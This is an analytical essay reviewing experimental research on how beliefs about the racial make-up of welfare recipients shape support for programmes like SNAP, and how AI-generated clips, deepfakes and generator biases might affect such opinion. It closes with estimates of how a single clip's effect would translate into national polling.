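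In experiment 1, seeing the high figure instead of the low one raised white people's estimate of the Black share of welfare recipients by 4.16 percentage points and the percentage who gave to the anti-welfare think tank by 2.98 points. Each extra point in the estimate therefore added about 0.7 points to the percentage who gave (2.98 / 4.16 ≈ 0.72).

| White participants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
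|---|---|---|
| Black share shown, low and high | 20% and 26% | 8% and 52% |
| Difference in believed share | 4.2 points | 36.9 points |
| Pro-welfare donors, low and high group | 35.8% and 33.2% | 29.2% and 25.6% |
| Anti-welfare donors, low and high group | 10.6% and 13.6% | 8.6% and 8.7% |
| Change in pro-welfare donors per point of belief | −0.63 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Change in anti-welfare donors per point of belief | +0.72 | 0.00 (not significant) |

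The division is valid only if the figures affected donations by changing beliefs about the recipients' race. Akesson and colleagues left out the people who saw no figure, because seeing any figure might make people think more about race. The design is convincing because it compares the high and low groups, which saw information in the same format and were about equally confident in their new guesses.

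In experiment 2, the high figure raised the believed Black share by 36.9 points and lowered the believed white share by 37.1, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. White participants may have been reacting to the smaller white share. The earlier study of beliefs about white poverty makes this plausible. Its title, as listed by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, states that such beliefs predict white Americans' welfare attitudes "above and beyond" beliefs about Black poverty.

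### From belief to donations

Suppose a SNAP clip raises white viewers' estimate of the Black share of recipients by 2 percentage points. Anti-welfare donations would rise by about 1.4 percentage points (2 × 0.72) based on experiment 1, and pro-welfare donations would fall by about 0.2 points (2 × 0.10) based on experiment 2.

The 1.4 and 0.2 predictions are about different behaviour, so they can't be added together or treated as high and low estimates of the same effect. Participants could give money to the pro-welfare think tank, give it to the anti-welfare one, or keep it. Someone who keeps the money instead of giving it to the pro-welfare think tank lowers the percentage who support that side without raising the percentage who support the other. Giving money to have welfare reduced is also a stronger step than declining to defend it, and few participants took it.

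The experiments' results still differ widely when the same outcome is compared. The estimated effect on pro-welfare donations was about six times bigger in experiment 1, and the effect on anti-welfare donations appeared only in that experiment. Akesson and colleagues suggest that the samples differed and that people may respond differently to different figures. Both figures in experiment 1 were lower than most people's original guess, while the 52 percent in experiment 2 was much higher.

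The estimate is also imprecise. It divides the change in donations by the change in beliefs, which was only 4 points in Experiment 1, so chance variation in donations is magnified. The 95 percent confidence interval for the experiment's anti-welfare estimate runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points of donations for each point of belief. For the imagined clip, that would mean 0.2 to 2.7 points of donations.

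The researchers also counted a significant result for either think tank as evidence that beliefs about race have an effect. This gave each experiment two opportunities to produce a significant result by chance, and the significant result was for a different think tank each time. However, all four estimates were either in the expected direction or zero. When the researchers combined the experiments, each point of belief reduced pro-welfare donations by 0.12 points, which would be very unlikely by chance, and had no clear effect on anti-welfare donations.

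The combined estimate, which is the better guide, implies that the imagined clip would cut pro-welfare donations by about a quarter of a percentage point. Akesson and colleagues write that a 10-point change in belief matters as much for anti-welfare donations as being conservative instead of liberal, but that comparison uses only the steep estimate from experiment 1.

In the combined data, white participants who believed that a larger share of recipients were Black were slightly less likely to agree that recipients are poor through no fault of their own, but their views on whether welfare works did not change. This suggests they were reacting to whether recipients deserved help, although the researchers point out that people may use such judgements to excuse a racial preference. In experiment 2, about 42 percent of white participants who gave to the anti-welfare think tank said they had taken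 race into account.

Conservatives did not respond more strongly than liberals, which is surprising given the mortgage experiment. Among the 1,846 Black participants in experiment 1, beliefs about recipients' race had no significant effect on donations. That group was smaller, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one it found among white participants.

A journal version by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2026) keeps the main conclusion that believing a larger share of welfare recipients are Black reduces support for welfare. The evidence for this is good, at least for white Americans who take online surveys. Nobody has measured how much one clip changes people's estimates of that share, and a clip of one invented woman may not change them much.

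### Asking about race and giving the true figure

A clip could also lower support without teaching viewers anything about who receives SNAP. Akesson and colleagues tested this in experiment 2 with white people who saw no figures. Among those who reached the donation question before guessing the racial make-up of recipients, about 30 percent gave to the pro-welfare think tank, compared with about 25 percent of those who guessed first, a difference of 4.9 percentage points.

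Making people think about recipients' race lowered support for welfare as much as raising their guess of the Black share of recipients by about 40 points would, using the combined estimate. This may be the more important finding for SNAP clips, since a clip can easily make someone think about recipients' race without changing their guess. The researchers call this effect priming, but they reported it as a fall in average support and did not report a wider gap between people with different racial attitudes.

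The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 10 points, and there was no matching rise in anti-welfare donations. An explicit question about percentages also draws more attention to race than a short video might, although a video's face, voice and comment section could add to its influence.

In experiment 1, showing white people a figure close to the true Black share of welfare recipients, 20 percent, had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave to either think tank. If overestimating the Black share makes people less generous, this correction should have increased support for welfare. People who saw the figure gave to the pro-welfare think tank 0.6 percentage points more often than those who saw no figure, and to the anti-welfare one 1.5 percentage points less often.

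Akesson and colleagues suggest that learning the true figure for recipients' racial make-up raised support, but thinking about race lowered it, so the two effects cancelled out. However, everyone in experiment 1, including the people who saw no figure, had already guessed the racial make-up of recipients before the donation question, so both groups had race in mind. The group that saw the true figure got more reminders of race, so some cancelling is possible, but the difference in how much the two groups were thinking about race was smaller than this explanation requires.

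A simpler possibility is that the true figure could change donations only slightly. After seeing it, white participants still guessed a Black share of about 27 percent on average, down around 11 points. At the combined estimate of 0.12, that drop would raise pro-welfare donations by 1.3 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. At the steep estimate from experiment 1, anti-welfare donations would have fallen by about 8 points, but they fell by only 1.5. The small size of this fall is also evidence that the steep estimate is too high.

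### Corrections that lasted a month

*Can Incorrect Beliefs about the Racial Composition of Welfare and Unemployment Insurance* (Carpenter, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer pair of experiments with a more hopeful result. The researchers surveyed a broadly representative sample of Americans three times, a month apart, in the summer of 2024. Some participants answered questions about Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the cash programme that replaced AFDC, and others about unemployment insurance.

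Participants guessed how many of every 100 adult recipients were Black. A random half then learned the true number, which was 29 for TANF and 18 for unemployment insurance. Everyone used a slider to say how the benefit should change, from −100 percent (abolish it) to +100 percent (double it).

On average, respondents guessed that 30 of every 100 TANF recipients were Black, which was almost exactly right. Respondents in Akesson and colleagues' study greatly overestimated the Black share, and the wording probably explains part of the difference. Carpenter and colleagues first told everyone that 13 of every 100 American adults were Black, which removed one common source of error. They also asked about a single programme with a higher Black share. The widespread belief that most recipients are Black may therefore come partly from a general difficulty with estimating the size of minorities.

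The average guess was accurate, but individual guesses ranged from 1 to 100 and predicted support. Among people who had not learned the true number, each extra point in the guess was associated with wanting a TANF increase 0.4 percentage points smaller. Someone who guessed 49 would typically want an increase about 8 points smaller than someone who guessed 29.

*Does Racial Animus Determine Redistributive Policy in the U.S.?* (Carpenter, Guzman and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that learning the true number flattened this relationship. This would happen if people who had guessed too high became more supportive and people who had guessed too low became less supportive. For example, someone who dislikes helping Black recipients might support welfare more after learning that the true number is below their guess of 65 in every 100, while a similar person who had guessed 5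 might support it less after learning that the number is higher.

Correcting people's guesses about who receives welfare can therefore change many individual opinions while leaving average support about the same, especially when the average guess is already right. The researchers do not think information about actual recipients will solve the problem.

They think their result contradicts Akesson and colleagues', and suspect the difference comes from how each study asked for guesses. The studies also measured support differently, and a slider can register a change of mind too slight to make someone redirect $100. But most of Akesson and colleagues' participants had guessed too high, so correcting them should have raised average support in that study, and the two studies do not fully agree.

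The corrections also lasted. Among people whose TANF guess was initially 20 points too high, those who hadn't been shown the true number were still about 10 points too high, on average, a month later. Those who had been shown it were about 3 points too high. The survey gave them a plain statistic and paid them for accuracy, which is an unusually good setting for learning.

Other kinds of information may increase support for welfare more than racial statistics do. In *The Effect of Informational and Empathy-Enhancing Interventions on Redistributive Preferences*, Lendway surveyed rural white Republicans, who tend to oppose expanding benefits. Messages that gave information or encouraged empathy increased their support for expanding Medicaid and Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare covers people of every income, so the result may not apply to food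 benefits, but it suggests that this audience can be persuaded.

### Programmes with a weaker racial image

Race mattered much less for unemployment insurance than for TANF, and the difference was statistically significant. For each extra percentage point in people's guesses of the Black share of recipients, the increase in unemployment benefits they supported was only about 0.1 percentage points smaller, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Correcting their guesses had no effect on their support for unemployment insurance.

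Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to the programmes' histories and to how deserving people think the recipients are. Their participants considered unemployed workers more deserving than TANF recipients and less to blame for their situation. This fits the idea that recipients' race matters most when people already suspect the recipients of not trying.

But the two programmes differ in more than their racial image. People must have worked to qualify for unemployment insurance. It also pays more, with a maximum of $1,852 a month in a typical state in 2021, compared with $498 for a family of three on TANF. Participants saw the typical benefit before choosing a change, so they had less reason to want to raise unemployment benefits.

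People also infer recipients' race from a programme's rules. In a pre-registered experiment, *Who Benefits?* found that features such as a work requirement changed what people assumed about the race and national origin of those who would benefit. An argument about SNAP's work rules may therefore change who people imagine its recipients are, even when nobody mentions race.

Callaghan and Olson (2017), in *Unearthing the Hidden Welfare State*, tried to give the reputation of welfare to a programme without a strong racial image. They chose the Earned Income Tax Credit, which reduces taxes for low-paid workers and sends some of them a payment. One group read a neutral description. A second group also read that 75 percent of those eligible were Black. A third group read that the credit was a "welfare benefit" and that its recipients were much more likely to be poor, Black, unmarried and parents.

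Only the version with the full stereotype significantly reduced support among racially resentful people. Stating that most eligible people were Black did not strengthen the link between resentment and support for welfare. Average support fell by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a four-point scale with both racial versions, though some of those differences were indistinguishable from chance in other analyses.

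This experiment's content most resembles the July 2025 clip, with its unmarried Black mother of six. It suggests that the whole character matters more than skin colour. It can't show which part of the character caused the effect, because the description changed the programme's name, the recipients' race and their family life at once. Some of the effect may come from the word "welfare", which lowers support for spending by itself.

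A few sentences could also change how people see a little-known tax credit more than a video clip could change how they see SNAP, which they may already strongly associate with race.

Ali and colleagues found a similar limit in their pandemic experiments. Their March 2021 message about Black and Hispanic people's suffering reduced support for taxes on wealth and high incomes, but did not similarly reduce support for universal health insurance or a federal job guarantee. They argue that a programme for everyone is harder to see as a transfer to one group. SNAP lacks this protection because it serves only people with low incomes.

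### When white Americans feel their status is under threat

The experiments so far change what people see or believe, and treat their racial attitudes as fixed. The sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer argued that these attitudes can also change. In their theory, white Americans who feel they are losing their advantage become more resentful of minorities, and then turn against programmes they think mainly help minorities.

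Stanford News' *Perceived threat to racial status leads to opposition of welfare* (2018) describes two experiments, with 400 participants. In one, participants saw a graph that either emphasised the present white majority or showed the white share of the population falling to 40 percent by 2060. They then had to cut $500 million from a budget with nine spending areas. White participants cut $28 million from welfare if they had seen the present majority and $51 million if they had seen the decline. Those who had seen the decline also expressed more racial resentment and more opposition to welfare.

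The near doubling looks less dramatic when compared with an equal cut to all nine areas, which would take about $56 million from each. Even the white participants who had read about their group's decline cut welfare by slightly less than that, though the graph reduced how much they protected it.

The other experiment is more informative about perceived race. Participants saw information suggesting either that white people's income advantage had grown or that white incomes had fallen. They then judged two programmes, one they believed mostly helped minorities and one they believed mostly helped white people. The information about falling white incomes reduced white participants' support only for the programme they associated with minorities. A general wish to save money doesn't explain this result, because it would have lowered support for both programmes.

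The researchers made up the data in the graphs, according to MPR News' *Why more white Americans oppose government welfare programs* (2018). This does not invalidate the comparison, because they chose at random who saw which graph. But they also chose how severe the threat looked, and real news might frighten people less.

Wetts and Willer also used American National Election Studies surveys, which showed that from 2008 white Americans' racial resentment rose and their views of welfare diverged from those of minorities. They link these changes to Barack Obama's election during a recession. Because the election and the recession happened in the same year, the surveys can't separate the effect of Obama's race from that of the economy.

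Some of the SNAP clips portray Black women as living comfortably at the expense of working taxpayers. A white viewer who is short of money could conclude that other people are getting ahead unfairly. If so, a clip might increase resentment as well as give existing resentment more influence on opinion of welfare. Nobody appears to have tested this with the clips, and a boast about selling benefits threatens white status much less directly than a graph of white population decline does.

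Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that living through the arrival of food stamps produced a political divide between racial groups that lasted about fifty years. *Dissecting Racial Politicization* (Avenancio-León, Howard and Mullins, 2026) studied the programme's spread from county to county in the 1960s and 1970s. It used records of 175 million voters to compare people who were already adults when food stamps arrived with people who grew up with the programme in place.

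This study covers voting patterns after a real expansion of benefits, so it can't isolate what people believed about recipients' race. But it concerns the same programme as the clips, unlike most of the experiments.

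## What generated video adds to an existing stereotype

AI generators have mainly made it easier to produce convincing scenes like those in the SNAP clips, which people can also stage with actors. Little of what happens in the clips is new. Reagan was already describing a woman who lived well at taxpayers' expense in 1976, and Gilliam invented a welfare recipient for his 1999 experiment, showing her as Black to some viewers and white to others.

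*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) describes how much work it took to make a deepfake in 2019. A deepfake shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, in this case a Dutch politician making a joke. The researchers collected about 25 hours of video, transcribed about 12 hours of his speech, and trained one AI model to imitate his voice and another to match his lips to the words. The result was five seconds of altered footage, in which his mouth sometimes moved like that of a ventriloquist's dummy. By October 2025, a Sora user could get a ten-second scene by typing a request. One person can therefore publish many variations on the same character, and only one of them needs to spread.

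The clips also look like eyewitness evidence. Reagan's listeners had only his word for what the woman in his story had done, but viewers of the Atlanta clip seem to see a woman confess to a reporter. Fake street interviews have since appeared elsewhere. *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews* (Atkinson, 2026), from the Australian news agency AAP, examines a Facebook page that deceived many users with invented passers-by talking about politics. Because these interviews don't need actors, no actor can later reveal that they were staged.

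Changing the speaker's race used to require photographing or filming another person. Wack and Parry (2025, *Synthetic Diversity*) used a commercial service to create six speakers for an experiment in South Africa. The speakers differed in ethnicity and gender but read the same text.

Generated video lets far more people make clips that use racial stereotypes about welfare, and software determines many details that a writer or casting director used to choose. None of this makes a generated clip more persuasive than a staged one.

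### Stereotypes in the generators

When someone asks for a video of a nurse without describing the nurse's appearance, the generator fills it in from patterns in the material it learned from. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these patterns in 3,660 five-second videos, in 122 sets of 30, from an earlier version of Sora that had no sound. Videos of people showed a face against a grey background to limit the influence of scenery on the results.

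VEAT stands for Video Embedding Association Test. It works in four steps:

1. Take a frame from the video every quarter of a second, which gives 20 frames.
2. Use CLIP, an AI model that represents pictures as lists of numbers, to turn each frame into such a list. Similar pictures get similar lists. Average the 20 lists to get one for the whole video.
3. Compare that list with the lists for videos of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "poison".
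4. Compare the results for two groups of people.

The last two steps use these calculations:

association = average similarity to pleasant videos − average similarity to unpleasant videos

*d* = (average association in group 1 − average association in group 2) ÷ standard deviation of all the associations

Suppose videos of white people have an average association of 0.03, videos of Black people have an average of 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then *d* is 1, which researchers usually call a large difference. As a check, Sun and colleagues compared flowers with insects and got a *d* of 1.54 in favour of flowers. Across ten categories of picture, their results correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of pleasantness.

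| Group 1 and group 2 | *d* (positive if group 1 is closer to "pleasant") |
|---|---|
| White people and Black people | 1.13 |
| White men and Black men | 1.41 |
| White women and white men | 1.15 |
| Black women and white men | 1.35 |
| Black women and white women | 0.24 (not significant) |

Sora's videos of white people were much closer to "pleasant" than its videos of Black people, but the gap seems to come mainly from the videos of men. Black women scored slightly higher than white women. With only 30 videos in each group, the 95 percent interval for that comparison runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.75, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. Most of the people in the SNAP clips are Black women, and the study gives no reason to think that Sora made Black women look less pleasant than white women by default.

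The measurements also depend on CLIP, which was trained on internet pictures and may have learned the same associations as Sora, so some of the gap between white and Black men could come from CLIP. Sun and colleagues had people check the results for jobs and awards, but the check on pleasantness used general categories of picture and did not test how CLIP treats race.

The researchers requested videos for 17 occupations and seven awards without specifying race or gender, then measured whether the faces were closer to Sora's white or Black faces. The whiter an occupation's workforce, the more its videos leaned white, with a correlation of 0.83. Even the videos for the five occupations that people associate with Black workers leaned slightly white (an average *d* of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for five white-associated occupations). Work clothes distorted some of the occupation results. People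 judged that more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of three occupations (doctors, engineers and software developers) showed men, but the test found only a small to medium lean towards men.

Welfare recipients were not among the groups in the study. About a quarter of real SNAP recipients are Black, but generators learn from pictures. If pictures of welfare recipients on the internet resemble the ones Gilens counted in magazines, generated recipients could be Black much more often than real ones.

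Sun and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid bias. It reduced the lean towards white people and men in the occupations they dominate, but it also shifted the other occupations away from white people and men. Janitors, postal workers and security guards went from leaning white to leaning Black. A similar instruction might make generated welfare recipients Black more often, strengthening the stereotype it was meant to weaken.

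### Stereotypes in the story

A SNAP clip has a plot and dialogue as well as a face. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min et al., 2026) tested whether stereotypes become more common when a model has to tell a story. The researchers wrote requests about two people without saying which one had some trait or caused some problem. They asked six image models to produce a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic for each request. They then judged whether each of about 2,400 results matched the stereotype, reversed it or left it unclear which person was meant.

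The four commercial models matched the stereotype in 25.9 percent of photographs, about 35.5 percent of storyboards and about 44 percent of comics. Reversals also became more common. When the published rates for English requests are averaged, 42 percent of comics matched the stereotype and 41 percent reversed it. About two-thirds of the English photographs didn't single out either person, compared with 17 percent of the comics. The story formats therefore mainly made the models more likely to pick one of the two people, and in English they picked the stereotyped person only slightly more often than the other. The gap was wider in Korean, where 46 percent of comics matched the stereotype and 34 percent reversed it. All these averages combine seven kinds of stereotype, only one of which covers race and nationality.

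The reasons the models invented are more relevant to welfare. In one scenario, a truck driver and an optometrist both fail to help with an event. The models tended to portray the truck driver as confused or incompetent and the optometrist as busy. People make a similar distinction when they decide whether someone is poor through bad luck or their own fault. A generated story could therefore influence who they think deserves help, even if the request said nothing about character.

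Park and colleagues also made 24 videos with Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, using three scenarios unrelated to race. In one scenario, the videos often portrayed a truck driver as incompetent, and Veo added canned laughter to one scene after he failed. In another, they often reversed the stereotype, portraying a nurse as more dependent on others than a blind person. The sample is too small to establish how often generated videos contain stereotypes, but it shows that sound can convey them too.

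It is hard to know how much of the stereotyping in the SNAP clips came from the generator. The watermelon in the July clip could have come from the generator or from the clip's maker, and nobody but the maker can tell without seeing the original request. The recurring story about a Black woman who abuses her benefits looks more like the makers' choice.

### Video against text

People usually worry about generated video because they expect viewers to believe what they see. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested this with real footage in two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The experiments used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or got neither. The table shows the differences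 between these conditions, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events really happened, video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Intention to share, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

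Video made people noticeably more confident that the events were real, but it was only slightly better than text at changing their minds. Its advantage in persuasion was 0.08 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. Across all 72 messages, the largest estimated advantage in persuasion was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief.

These experiments may understate what video adds to a clip about fraud. One of the messages showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. A viewer can be certain that Sanders said it and still disagree, because the footage isn't evidence about whether college should be free. But a viewer who believes that the woman's confession in the Atlanta clip happened has a reason to think that people sell their benefits, so extra belief could lead to more persuasion than it did in the experiments.

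The experiments also showed everyone the message, whereas people scrolling through a feed can skip it. According to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg later investigated whether video's real advantage is that it catches and holds attention. If so, more people would watch a clip about SNAP than would read a post making the same claim, even if the two were equally persuasive to those who finished them.

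Two experiments from 2026 are consistent with Wittenberg and colleagues' results. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The stories came as text, with AI-generated still pictures, or with real video taken out of context. People found the video more credible and engaging than text, but only for the Ukraine stories.

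The experiment that comes closest to testing whether generated video changes views on policy is *Let's Get Reel* (2026), which concerned foreign policy. Participants got the same kind of scenario in one of four forms:

- an AI-generated video
- a long text with AI-generated pictures
- a long text without pictures
- a short text

The researchers had expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions and change policy preferences the most, but it did neither. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text without pictures, and marginally weaker than those of the long text with pictures. All three long versions had larger effects than the short text.

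This is good evidence that generated video has no special power over opinion, but it is weaker evidence about how much a 15-second clip can change opinion. The short text had the weakest effect, which suggests that the amount of detail mattered, and a SNAP clip has little time for detail. But the clips may need less explanation than a foreign crisis does, because American viewers already know the "welfare queen" story.

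### Deepfakes of politicians

Most early experiments on AI-made political video used deepfakes of politicians. Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and disinformation*, reports one in which three groups, totalling 2,005 British adults, watched different versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not directly mislead people, and a similar proportion of each group was wrong about the video.

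Dobber and colleagues also measured attitudes. In their deepfake, a leading Christian Democrat appears to joke about the crucifixion, which they expected would offend his party's religious voters. They showed either the deepfake or the original footage to 278 Dutch adults, about half of them Christian. Those who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the original. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is quite large for five seconds of altered video.

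Ratings of the politician's party fell from 4.76 to 4.46 on an eleven-point scale, which could easily be chance. A viewer of the SNAP clips can likewise despise the woman on the screen and think no worse of the programme. The comparison isn't exact, because viewers know that a politician is only one member of a party, while the clips present each woman as typical of people on SNAP.

The joke did not have the expected effect on Christians in general. The politician's ratings dropped most clearly among people with no religion, perhaps because his supporters made excuses for him. People who had voted for his party rated him almost the same after the deepfake (4.89) as after the original (4.95).

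Dobber and colleagues found that very religious people who had voted for the politician's party rated both him and the party lower if they had seen the deepfake, and suggested that targeting the right audience could make a deepfake more powerful. But this comparison involved 14 people who saw the deepfake and 10 who did not. The result for the politician is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in just the expected direction. The overall effect on the politician's ratings is much more believable than the claim about targeting.

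Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran a much larger study in autumn 2020, published as *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). They showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a news feed like Facebook's. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people shown them, and the audio deceived 44 percent of those who heard it.

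The deepfake also lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio or text did. In an earlier draft of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, people who saw the video rated her 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no fake story. A traditional attack ad lowered her ratings about as much as the deepfake did.

These results may be out of date, because the fakes were crude by current standards. In a more recent experiment, described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6 percent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent after a better deepfake from a paid service. But the effect on political attitudes was modest, and was absent for one of the two stories. Better technology seems to have increased deception more than persuasion,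 the same pattern Wittenberg and colleagues found with real video.

### People with no record to check

Results for deepfaked politicians may not apply to the women in the SNAP clips, because viewers judge a politician's words partly by what they already know about that politician. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) showed 601 people a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, and asked for their thoughts. In one version she called for the parties to come together, as she had in real life. In the others she attacked her own party or praised her opponents.

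People who distrusted the plausible version mostly doubted Pelosi's sincerity rather than the video. Those who saw the implausible versions also questioned whether the footage was genuine.

Barari, Lucas and Munger found a similar pattern when they asked people to pick out deepfakes from eight news videos. Eighty-nine percent identified a fake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation as president, but only 21 percent identified one in which Hillary Clinton criticised an opponent's tax plan. A president's resignation would have been major news around the world, so viewers could easily tell that it had not happened.

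An invented woman in Atlanta has no speeches, voting record or press office. Viewers can check her only against their idea of what SNAP recipients are like, which gives the stereotype a role before persuasion even begins. A standard rule of probability shows how this could work:

odds that a clip is real = odds before hearing what she says × (chance of these words in a real clip ÷ chance of these words in a fake)

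Two viewers can judge the same clip differently solely because they hold different beliefs about welfare recipients. Suppose both watch a street interview in which a recipient boasts about selling benefits. Before the boast, both think the interview is as likely to be real as fake, so the odds that it is real are 1. Both also think that half of all fakes would include such a boast. The first viewer believes that a quarter of real interviews with recipients would include one, so the odds fall to 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, or a 33 percent chance that the clip is real. The second believes that only one in a hundred would, so the odds fall to 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, or a chance of about 2 percent.

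If people reason even roughly like this, the clips will be most convincing to viewers who already accept the stereotype. These viewers may also have the least room to become more hostile to SNAP. The clips could therefore deceive many people but change few opinions, though they might still make some viewers more certain of a view they held loosely.

Invented people also lack loyal supporters like the voters who seem to have protected the Dutch politician from the deepfake. People who support SNAP may still defend the programme by assuming that the TikTok clip is fake or that the woman in it is unusual, but people without strong views have less reason to do so.

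So experiments with deepfakes of politicians probably underestimate how easily a video of an invented welfare recipient can fool people. It is much less clear whether they also underestimate the effect on policy views, since they mostly measured feelings about a person. A video may also affect viewers' opinions without fooling them, as PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports for politicians.

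### Changing a generated speaker's ethnicity

Wack and Parry's experiment used invented people and varied their ethnicity, so it resembles the SNAP clips more than the politician studies do. It concerned the movement for the Western Cape to leave South Africa. Most people associate that movement with the white minority, but groups close to it had started using AI to invent non-white supporters. Wack and Parry copied one of these groups' advertisements for the experiment.

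The researchers recruited people from the Western Cape online between May and July 2024. After exclusions, they had 875 participants: 441 Black, 283 people of colour (an official category in South Africa, distinct from Black) and 151 white. Of these, 745 watched a man deliver the advertisement in front of a blue background. Participants were randomly shown a man who was Black, white or a person of colour, and he always said the same words. Half the videos carried a note that AI tools had created them. The other 130 participants saw no video.

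Everyone then guessed how many out of every 100 residents would vote for independence and rated their own warmth towards the movement from 0 to 100. Among those who saw no video, average warmth was 65 for white participants, 42 for people of colour and 31 for Black participants.

The table gives the results as standardised coefficients (β), which are smaller than differences in standard deviations and need converting.

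| Comparison | Perceived public support | Personal warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Black speaker compared with white speaker | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Speaker from the viewer's own group compared with another speaker, all viewers | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Black speaker compared with another speaker, Black viewers | 0.12 (significant) | 0.10 |
| AI label compared with no label, all viewers | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Only one of these effects was statistically significant. Black viewers who saw a Black speaker gave higher estimates of the movement's public support than Black viewers who saw someone else. The difference was about 7 more supporters in every 100 residents, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 14. This is converted from a β of 0.12, given that about a third of viewers saw the Black speaker and the estimates had a standard deviation of 29 points.

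Black viewers' own warmth also rose by about 7 points, but answers to this question varied more, and the interval includes zero. A larger study might well find both effects, or neither. If the six tests in the first three rows were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, speakers who share the viewer's ethnicity are better at increasing both personal support and perceived public support, but these results only weakly support that conclusion. Across all viewers, neither effect was significant, and even among Black viewers, only the effect on perceived support was. The comparisons in the table also leave out the people who saw no video, so they can show whether one speaker worked better than another, but not whether the advertisement persuaded anyone.

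The AI label made no significant difference, including among Black viewers, but this is weaker evidence against labels than it sounds. For personal warmth, the interval runs from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 2. Most viewers also seem to have suspected that the video was artificial, since the average answer was 2.84 on a scale from 0 (very unlikely to be AI) to 4 (very likely), so the label would have told many of them nothing new.

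People with better AI skills were more likely to think that AI had made the video. AI skills made less difference among viewers who shared the speaker's ethnicity, possibly because they examined the video less critically. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

Wack and Parry's most promising result concerns what people think others believe, and changing that is one of the four ways a SNAP clip could work. Someone could use the same technique to invent a Black critic of SNAP, suggesting that even Black Americans oppose the programme. But the clips that spread in 2025 mostly used a Black character to make recipients look bad, and much of the hostile reaction may have come from viewers of other races. Wack and Parry's experiment tested whether Black South Africans respond to a Black campaigner, so it can't show how white Americans respond to a Black woman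 boasting about fraud.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments used AI-generated clips about welfare, and no other published study appears to have. *Let's Get Reel* tested generated video and policy, but not welfare. Wack and Parry varied the speaker's ethnicity in a campaign about independence. Gilliam's experiment covered race and welfare, but it used still photographs of a sympathetic mother.

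Researchers could repeat Gilliam's experiment fairly cheaply with generated clips of a Black woman and a white woman. They would have to check that the clips differed only in race, because a generator might also change the woman's expression, voice or clothes. Before their main experiment, Wack and Parry asked 72 students to rate how realistic their speakers looked, and then used only the men because the men's ratings were more balanced across ethnic groups. For a welfare clip, researchers would also want ratings of how friendly, poor and honest each woman seemed, since a difference in any of these could look like an effect of race.

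## From one viewing to national opinion

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that one SNAP clip lowered support for the programme by 5 percentage points. National support would fall by far less, because most Americans would never see the clip and many of those who did would drift back towards their earlier view. The calculation is a multiplication:

change in national opinion = share of people exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts

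If 10 percent of adults see the clip and a third of its 5-point effect lasts, national support falls by about 0.17 percentage points (0.10 × 5 × ⅓). That is roughly 450,000 of the 270 million adults in the United States.

An ordinary poll could not detect this change. In a poll of 1,000 people, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points, which is 26 times the change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, pollsters would have to interview about 1.4 million people before the clip appeared and another 1.4 million afterwards.

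Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | Exposed | Effect on those exposed | Share that lasts | Change in national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 5 points | one third | 0.17 points |
| Weak clip | 10% | 1 point | one third | 0.03 points |
| Opinion straight after viewing | 10% | 5 points | all | 0.5 points |
| Half the country sees a clip | 50% | 5 points | one third | 0.8 points |
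| Half the country, no decay | 50% | 5 points | all | 2.5 points |
| Half the country, strong clip, no decay | 50% | 10 points | all | 5 points |

Only the change in the last row exceeds the margin of error for the difference between two ordinary polls. A change of 0.8 points could still matter in a close election if it affected how people voted and not just what they told pollsters.

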